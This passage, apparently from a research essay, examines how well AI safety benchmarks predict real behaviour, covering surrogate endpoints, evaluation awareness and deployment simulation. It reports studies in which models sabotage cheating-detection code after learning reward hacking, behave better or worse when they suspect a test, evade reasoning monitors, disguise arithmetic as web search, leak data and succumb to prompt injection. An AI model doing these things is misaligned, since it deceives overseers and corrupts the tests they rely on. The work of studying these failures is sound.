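An OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), found much less agreement. It compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations from many sources, covering deception, flattery, factual accuracy, medical advice and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107. This is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers shuffled the scores among models 10,000 times, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data.

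Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the common factor could predict results on an evaluation that wasn't used to calculate it. They left out one evaluation at a time, calculated the common factor (the first component) from the others, and used it to rank the models on the missing one. The average rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, and it fell to 0.165 after they removed the effect of general capability. At 0.288, about 40% of models above the median on the common factor would be below the median on the missing evaluation. Some evaluations meant to measure the same thing also didn't agree closely, including two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks.

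The average correlation was 0.54 across the 24 models and 0.107 across the 13, plausibly for two reasons. First, the 13 models all came from one company and probably resembled one another, which would weaken correlations, while the 24 ranged from leading commercial systems to small open ones. Second, the same judge graded the 24 models on every behaviour in the same kind of conversation, which could strengthen correlations, while the 13 models were given 33 varied evaluations. Running those 33 evaluations on the 24 models would help to show which difference matters more.

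### Whether a shared judge could create the factor

A shared judge could make scores on unrelated safety properties correlate. Suppose that 37 properties are unrelated, but the judge gives higher scores to models whose writing style it favors, and this preference accounts for 54% of the variation in every score. Each pair of scores would then have a correlation of 0.54, and the first component would account for about 55% of the variation. This is close to the 60.2% that Petrova and Burden found, even though the properties in this example have nothing in common.

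On 50 conversations, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.84 with the average grades of human raters. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, models from OpenAI and Google, regraded about 450 conversations and favoured Anthropic's models by about as much as the Anthropic judge did. These results are good evidence that the judge doesn't favour its own maker, but weaker evidence that it doesn't favour a careful, polite style, which people and other models may favour too. The human raters and the judge also gave similar grades for different reasons. Their agreement on which faults a conversation contained was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

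A stronger check would be to have one judge score half of the behaviours and a different judge score the other half, then see whether the two sets of scores still agreed. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a subject did, which suggests that agreement would fall somewhat. The OpenAI study used many formats and graders and still found a factor, so a shared judge is unlikely to explain all of the agreement. Some common tendency probably exists, but it is weaker than the 60.2% suggests.

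### Agent benchmarks that can't replace one another

Someone choosing a model as an agent might use whichever safety score is available. *Safety, or Just Capability?* tests whether that is reasonable for four agent-safety benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in stored records. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks.

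Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the harmless records on R-Judge, the best result of any model. But it missed more of the unsafe records, so it scored only 0.702, barely above the 0.690 for always answering "unsafe".

The rankings also differ for models that completed three of the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, but it was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge and one of the three worst on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. A buyer who took the AgentHarm result as a sign of general safety would have picked a model that attackers could easily redirect.

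An early result from the same project shows how easily a small sample can suggest a relation that a larger one doesn't support. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records tended to be less safe on AgentHarm (rank correlation −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between good judgement and refusing to do harm. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out all of one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

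The relation between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards) held up better. Across 19 models, the correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, and resampling the developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. OpenAI models graded both tests, which could have inflated the correlation, but it fell only to 0.67 when a Google model graded AgentHarm. The link makes sense because both tests measure willingness to help with harm. AgentHarm's correlation with a test of whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional offices was only 0.13, which could easily be chance.

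*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports even less consistent rankings. The researchers ran 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. They measured how well the four benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are the same and averages 0.25 for four random ones. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10, and random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time.

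Some models did relatively well on one benchmark and poorly on the other. xAI's Grok 4.20 did worst on AgentHarm, with a harm score of 0.74, but best on AgentDojo, where planted instructions succeeded in 40% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.06 on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded.

This doesn't prove that the four benchmarks measure independent properties. Ten of the 12 models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that test barely distinguished between them. Every AgentDojo attack also succeeded against three leading models, while every InjecAgent attack against them failed, although both tests concern prompt injection. The researchers attribute the AgentDojo result to capable models following any instruction they read, but this doesn't explain why the same models didn't follow the instructions on InjecAgent. The attacks may differ in an important way, or one of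 the tests may be faulty. Either way, a good result on one test didn't support a claim about the other.

### Changing one behaviour to see whether others change

Comparing existing models can't show whether two behaviours have a common cause. Researchers can learn more by training a model on one behaviour and measuring others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the trained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

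In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, and training on the same code produced no broad change in the model. Both this model and the one trained without that explanation would have failed a benchmark that counted security flaws, but only the second had become hostile in other ways. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so tests without the phrase would have missed the change.

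Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data. Edward Turner and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to give bad medical advice, its score on a set of general alignment questions fell by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

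A second model received the same medical training after being rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. Its score on a health benchmark fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the first model's 0.35, but its score on the alignment questions fell by only 0.07. A similar drop in the health score would therefore support a claim about general misalignment in the first model but not in the second. The comparison doesn't show that rewarding good traits caused the difference, because the first model had not been through any reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some responses over others.

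The OpenAI study also found that training good behaviour in one subject can improve it in others. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with health conversations in which it was rewarded for the desired traits. It scored better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. On a coding task that can only be passed by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a similar experiment with conversations from many subjects, rewarding ordinary helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gain, so the improvement depended on what was rewarded and not only on the subject matter.

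Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The model trained on many subjects refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at requests that neither model refused, the average gain over 20 tests was still 0.110. But seven of those tests measured traits that the training had rewarded directly, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. Scores barely changed for deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003) and for secretly working against instructions (0.002). Training on good traits affected many other behaviours, but this is little reason to assume that it reduced scheming.

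The relation between two properties can change during training, and the clearest example is in a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

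The model then went through standard safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards it reportedly behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave when it acted as an agent. Before this training, bad behaviour in chats and in agent tasks had appeared together, so good behaviour in chat tests would have been evidence of good behaviour in agent tasks. After the training, it was little evidence of that. More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which allowed it to keep cheating but greatly reduced its other misbehaviour.

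### What medicine learned about surrogate endpoints

Doctors have dealt with the same problem in drug trials. Waiting for patients to die or have strokes can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Doctors then infer the drug's effect on patients' health from its effect on the surrogate.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need for this inference to work. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome. The most demanding condition is

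P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This means that once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, we learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing whether the patient received the treatment. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. A correlation between surrogate and outcome among untreated patients doesn't establish this, because it contains no information about what else the treatment does.

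For an AI model, the treatment is a round of training, the surrogate is a benchmark score, and the outcome is the property that people care about. Suppose two models have the same honesty score, and one of them reached it through new training on honesty. Prentice's condition holds if the two are equally likely to sabotage code. If the newly trained model is more likely to, its score is weaker evidence that it won't sabotage code than the same score from the other model, so an evaluator needs to know how each model reached its score.

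The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a reasonable surrogate measure can be badly misleading. People who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would prevent deaths. In CAST, doctors first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to either continue with a drug or take a placebo.

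After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The extra beats were a warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs apparently also caused dangerous heart rhythms, which the count of extra beats didn't capture.

Blood pressure has a better record as a surrogate for stroke, because in trials of several types of drug, lowering it prevented strokes. This evidence links changes in the surrogate to changes in the outcome, whereas most of the AI studies above compare the scores of different models, which is closer to observing that people with more extra beats die sooner. The training experiments are closer to drug trials, but each covers only one or two kinds of training, and a surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another.

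### Why training on a benchmark can break the relation

A small model shows how the failure happens. Suppose a benchmark score *S* is the sum of two independent parts,

*S* = *T* + *M*

where *T* is the property of interest and *M* is everything else that earns points, such as recognising the style of the prompts or writing in the way that the grader likes. If *T* and *M* vary equally between models, the correlation between *S* and *T* is about 0.7. A company that chooses an existing model with a score two points above average can expect one of those points to come from *T*.

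Now suppose the company takes an average model and trains it on the benchmark until its score rises by two points. If the training improves only *M*, the model matches the chosen model's score, but its *T* has not changed. Prentice's condition fails, because a score two points above average comes with a one-point advantage in *T* for the chosen model and none for the trained one. This can happen without cheating, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward, and *M* may be easier to improve than *T*. The training could also make *T* worse while raising the total, as the heart drugs did.

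The health experiment suggests that training sometimes improves *T* as well. But the benchmark score can rise whether or not *T* improves, so evidence that *T* improved has to come from tests that don't reward the same *M*. Gains on evaluations with other subjects, formats and graders are therefore stronger evidence than gains on the benchmark used in training.

A model's benchmark results may also stop applying once it has been optimised for something else. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small chat models with rewards for pleasing simulated users. Half of the users would be pleased by bad advice, such as encouragement to start smoking, and the others by sound advice. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the first group, and whether its scores on seven safety benchmarks before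 this training had predicted the difference.

Most of the benchmark scores did not predict harm. When a general chatbot gave advice, better scores on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion, went with less harm (a correlation of −0.87). When the chatbot played a therapist, the correlation was +0.31 and could have been chance. Better scores on Discrim-Eval, which tests whether a model treats groups alike, went with less harm in the therapy setting (−0.64) but more harm when users asked about politics (+0.65). With seven benchmarks and three settings, we would expect about one significant result by chance, so the Discrim-Eval correlations may not mean much. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones, and another language model played the users.

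Testing the harmful behaviour itself before training didn't help much either. In the therapy setting, the versions of the Qwen model with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started out treating the two groups of users equally. The 4-billion version stayed that way for the first half of its training, then became more exploitative than even the two smallest versions. Eshuijs and colleagues could not have distinguished it from the two larger versions by its initial score. A developer who continues to train a model after testing it therefore has to repeat the test and check that the score still predicts what it did before.

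## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Even if a benchmark measures the right property and the developer has run it on the final version of the model, the score covers only the test requests, and users will send different ones. A perfect score on the test requests puts no upper limit on the harm from users' requests unless some assumption links the two sets.

One way to link them is to make two assumptions. The first is that the model responds to a request in the same way in a test and in use. The second concerns coverage. Suppose a share *s* of real requests are of kinds that never appear in the test, and every other kind is at most *k* times as common in use as in the test. Then

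harm rate in use ≤ *k* × harm rate in the test + *s*

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate in the test is 0.57%. If *k* is 3 and *s* is 2%, the bound for real use is 3.7%. Getting the same result on a hundred times as many prompts would only lower that bound to just over 2%, because the model could still answer every request of an untested kind harmfully. It probably wouldn't, but the test contains no evidence about that. To lower *s*, the designer has to add new kinds of request.

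Kaur calls this requirement distributional validity and lists it separately from having enough prompts. Which prompts are representative depends on the claim. A benchmark made up only of requests for help with crimes will overstate how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, since few of them ask for such help. It may also understate what a determined attacker could get, since attackers disguise their requests. A sample of ordinary conversations would give a better estimate for ordinary users but a worse one for attackers.

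### Recognising a test and acting differently

Predicting a model's behaviour in use from a test relies on the assumption that the model treats a request the same way in both. This assumption fails if the model can tell the two apart and changes its behaviour. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Recognition alone does not distort a score, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

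If the requests are otherwise alike, the distortion is the product of two differences:

harm rate in the test − harm rate in use = (*a*ₜ − *a*ᵤ) × (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

Here *a*ₜ is the share of test cases that the model classifies as tests, and *a*ᵤ is the share of real cases that it classifies as tests. The model's harm rate is *h*₁ in cases it classifies as tests and *h*₀ in all other cases.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test cases and 5% of real ones, and gives harmful answers 1% of the time when suspicious and 5% of the time otherwise. Its harm rate will be 1.8% in the test and 4.8% in use. If the 1% and 5% are swapped, so that suspicion makes harmful answers more likely, the harm rate will be 4.2% in the test and 1.2% in use. The model suspects a test equally often in both cases, so knowing how often it does so isn't enough to tell whether the harm rate in the test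 is higher than, lower than or close to the rate in use.

Adding prompts doesn't correct this kind of error. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all its answers reflect that decision. Suppose an unsafe model has an 80% chance of recognising a benchmark at the start, and behaves perfectly from then on if it does. It then has at least an 80% chance of passing, however long the benchmark is, so a pass cannot reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by more than a fifth.

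Researchers have two main ways to measure whether a model can recognise a test. They can show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, which measures what the model can work out when prompted. Or they can search for remarks about being tested in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. OpenAI also searches for what it calls metagaming, a broader category that includes any reasoning about oversight.

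By these measures, models are recognising tests more often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did about as well on most alignment evaluations. He argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean developers are losing ground. That would follow if awareness makes these models behave better, but the two findings he quotes don't show that it does. In the same report, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so counts of remarks about being tested may become less reliable too.

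### When suspicion makes a model look safer

Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The Decoder reported in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* that OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research found evidence of this in 2025. They trained two OpenAI models to follow a written rule against covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly in a test. After the training, the rate of covert actions across more than 180 test environments fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

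The training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed such remarks from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they added remarks of this kind, covert actions became rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests more readily, and that part would disappear in use.

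A model's behaviour can also depend on what kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides models' remarks about being tested into those that suppose the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions and those that suppose the user is testing its limits. On FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability, depending on how the researchers had altered its internal activity.

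Evaluators who try to make a test more realistic by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested face a problem if they treat that awareness as a single quantity. The model may comply more often if they mostly remove its suspicion that the test is about safety, and less often if they mostly remove its suspicion that the test is about ability.

### When models do worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, November 2026) compared six models' results on a safety evaluation with the decisions the same models made in comparable situations in real use. It studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluation than in real use.

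Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) compares an evaluation of whether agents respect warnings with real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The success rate was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the evaluation than in the real cases, depending on the model. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

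The agents often misidentified what the evaluation tested. Their success rate was 61.3% when they correctly inferred that it tested respect for warnings, 22.8% when they inferred that it tested resistance to prompt injection, and 46.1% overall. The two kinds of test are easy to confuse because a warning in a file looks much like an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent that has learned to ignore planted instructions will also ignore the warning, and so fail by doing what it infers the evaluation requires.

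These figures could still mislead, because some warnings may have been so badly written that agents both misjudged the purpose of the test and ignored the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what they told agents about the test. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the correct objective raised the rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered the rate substantially.

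The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models already suspected an evaluation in most of the test cases and so often learned nothing new from the announcement. A stronger experiment would put the announcement into real tasks, where models seldom suspect a test. The other results clearly show that beliefs about the objective can change the score. But an agent that learns that the test is about respecting warnings has more or less been told to respect them, so these results don't establish how much of the gap between testing and use came from the agents' own guesses. The models that most often named a wrong objective had the largest gaps, which supports the explanation, though with six models the pattern could be partly chance.

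The researchers also matched test cases with real ones only approximately, as they acknowledge. If the real warnings were clearer or the real tasks easier, models would have done better in use even without ever suspecting a test.

An evaluation can misjudge how often a model misbehaves and still rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published a month later, reports that models that scored better on this evaluation also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the evaluation to choose between two models, even though its success rate was too low by 10 points or more.

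If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, more unsafe models pass and the detection rate falls. If suspicion instead leads them to misread the task, more safe models fail and the false alarm rate rises. Marking down every score on the assumption that models always behave better in tests would have made the results for these six models less accurate.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

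A developer can avoid many of the artificial features of a test by using real conversations. OpenAI does this before some releases, in a procedure it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes five steps.

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model and deletes everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour, and the developer adds any it finds to the list of known ones.

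In the fourth step, the developer finalises the instructions for a grader, itself a language model, and uses it to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. If 15 in 100,000 replies misrepresent the use of a tool, the developer forecasts the same rate in real use. Finally, after release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

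Benchmark scores seldom come with such a precise prediction about real use, or with a check of whether the prediction came true. But the check is limited because the same grader scores both the simulation and real use. If the grader misses half of the lies in each, the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate of lying is twice as high.

Replayed conversations also seem to give the model few signs of a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts, labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of transcripts from conventional tests such as SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. Remarks about being tested were about as common in simulated conversations as in real ones. In the formula for distortion, *a*ₜ and *a*ᵤ are then nearly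 equal, so distortion is small even if suspicion strongly affects the model's behaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content that its rules forbid and lies about using tools. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the procedure after that model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

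The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Forecasts and true rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and any method that could tell the common ones from the rare ones would have a high correlation.

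A better standard is whether the simulation improves on simpler forecasts, and Williams and colleagues compared it with two. One assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in the previous model. The other, available only for forbidden content, used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The table shows how often the simulation had the smaller error.

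| Simulation compared with | Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Real rate changed by less |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Tests with difficult prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming no change on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in cases where something had changed, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the developer learns which cases those are only after release. Before then, a forecast of a small change could reflect a real change or an error of the usual size.

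The simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods made a prediction, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times, about as often as a coin toss. The difficult prompts also came from real conversations, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models misbehaved on them. This made them useful for finding old weaknesses but not for predicting how often a new model would misbehave in general.

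The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this to the user as a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have discovered it before that model's release. But they forecast a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times as high.

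To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the artificial conditions. These conditions accounted for most of the largest errors. Had they been perfectly realistic, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers find this encouraging because engineers can improve the conditions, whereas nobody can make future users behave like past ones.

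### Whether outsiders can make the same check

Governments and independent researchers usually can't see a company's conversations with its users. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it got free access to earlier OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and the researchers compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

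The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. In one comparison, forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that was two to three years old, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. That is surprisingly good for public data of that age. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the WildChat tests at about the rate seen in real use, although nobody had heard of that behaviour when the conversations took place.

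An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of three is enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but often not enough to choose between two models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately on each kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real ones.

Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can show, for example, that the model hid its uncertainty from the user. Withholding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

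The method did much worse on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other kinds. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and few in the sample resemble the long tasks people now give to agents.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each reply contained any misbehaviour. They could compare the result for 11 of the models with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973.

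That is odd, because WildChat consists largely of brief, everyday chats, and 3% of the sampled conversations contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is correct. The first is that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. The second is that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up or following instructions too readily, which would also appear in WildChat conversations. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

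Outsiders also depend on the company to learn how accurate the method is. Sheahan and Carroll could calculate the error in the WildChat forecasts only because they work at OpenAI and could see the real rates. An outside group that applied the method to another company's model would not know whether its forecasts were wrong by a factor of two or twenty.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses conversations that people had with an older model. If the new model can do something the old one couldn't, people will ask it for things that appear nowhere in the sample. The estimated 2.5-fold error under perfect conditions includes the effect of changes in what users asked between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but these are similar chat models, so the estimate is a poor guide to the error when a release gives users a powerful new tool. OpenAI recommends using the most recent conversations available, which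 helps when usage changes gradually, but those conversations won't include uses that only the new model makes possible.

OpenAI's sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data. Someone planning a crime has reason to choose a temporary chat or withhold permission, so the sample may underrepresent the people whose requests are most dangerous. The method also replaces only one reply in each conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments concerned the average rates of known misbehaviour. Replaying somebody else's conversation would not capture an attacker who draws out dangerous information over twenty messages, adjusting each one to the new model's last reply.

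Like any test with a limited number of trials, the method also can't measure rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial tests and red teams for such cases.

Replaying an agent's task also requires reproducing the systems it acts on. A single programming task may involve hundreds of commands that read files, change them or contact other computers. Repeating those commands on live systems would be dangerous, and the systems may have changed since the original task. OpenAI instead had another language model simulate the response to each command.

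It tried this on 120,000 tasks that its own employees had given to agents based on GPT-5.4. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of real commands and responses, and some read-only live sources. A judge then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would be guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

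These results come from one company's staff, whose work differs from that of most customers. They also show only that one judge couldn't tell the difference. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that inconsistencies in simulated responses can let a model detect that its environment is artificial, and that the next generation of models may easily detect simulations that the previous one did not. A developer would therefore have to repeat the comparison with real use for each new model, which is possible only after somebody has started using that model.

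Developers can begin with a limited release inside the company. In an account of its safeguards for long-running agents, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents and turned the failures into tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour when the model returned to use. Like the trials of blood pressure drugs, this evidence links a change in the score to a change in the outcome. The evidence covers kinds of failure that had already happened, and OpenAI could collect these failures only because it had let the model do real work before knowing that the model was safe.

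## When a benchmark is necessary for a property

If every model with a property passes a benchmark, then a model that fails the benchmark lacks the property. But a model can also fail because of a bad question, a mistaken grader or a faulty set-up, so a tester has to rule these out before concluding that the model lacks the property.

### When a fail counts against the model

Failing a benchmark shows that a model lacks a property when the property entails the tested behaviour, the test items and scoring are correct, and the test itself did not cause the failure.

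The first condition often fails because passing a benchmark requires more than having the property. For example, a benchmark for the property "never writes working malware" might ask for a program that lists the open ports on a network, and count writing it as a failure. Network administrators use such programs as well as attackers, so a model that fails this item may still have the property. Benchmarks for properties with the same name may also define them differently, so a model that fails one refusal benchmark may still refuse by another benchmark's definition.

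Scoring can count a loss of ability as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). After training on multiple-choice science questions, one model lost the ability to answer and responded to most of the unsafe requests with a single character. Llama Guard, a Meta model that grades safety, marked many of these responses as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime.

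A model can also fail because of the test setting. OpenAI's agents, for example, respected warnings less often in an evaluation than in real use. Sometimes the cause is a mistake in the evaluation. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

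A tester who can't guarantee all three conditions can still limit the false alarm rate by adding up how often each one fails. If 2% of models with the property fail because an item demands too much, 2% because of the grader and 1% because of the setting, the false alarm rate is at most 5%. A fail on a test with a 60% detection rate then multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by at least 12. If the grader's share rises to 10%, that minimum drops to 4.6. Testers can often reduce these error rates with little effort, because they can read the failed answers, grade them by hand and try to reproduce them.

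### Properties with several parts

An AI office assistant with access to email and a bank account might have to ask before spending money, keep private data private, and delete only what its user told it to delete. If "safe" means doing all three, passing an accurate test of each is necessary, but passing just one is not sufficient.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces that it designed to tempt models into mistakes, and the results show why the parts need separate scores. With the default user instructions, the model took no destructive actions, but its rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3% and its rate of data leaks was 4.5%. OpenAI also reports an overall rate of 3.0%, which doesn't show these differences.

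Doubts about the parts accumulate. If *xᵢ* is the probability that the model lacks part *i*, then

1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + …) ≤ P(the model has every part) ≤ 1 − (the largest *xᵢ*)

If a property has 20 parts and the probability that a model has each part is 99%, the probability that it has all of them is between 80% and 99%. It would be about 82% if the parts were independent, and higher if models that have one part tend to have the others.

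False alarms also accumulate across tests. If each of 20 tests wrongly fails 2% of safe models, up to 40% of safe models will fail at least one, or about a third if the errors are independent. Passing all 20 is then far from necessary for safety, although passing any one of them nearly is. Testers could let a model retake any test it fails. If the errors on the two attempts are independent, this cuts the combined false alarm rate to below 1%, but a test that detected 60% of unsafe models would now detect only 36%. A retake doesn't help if a faulty question caused the failure, because the model will fail again.

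### How mis-scored items limit the pass mark

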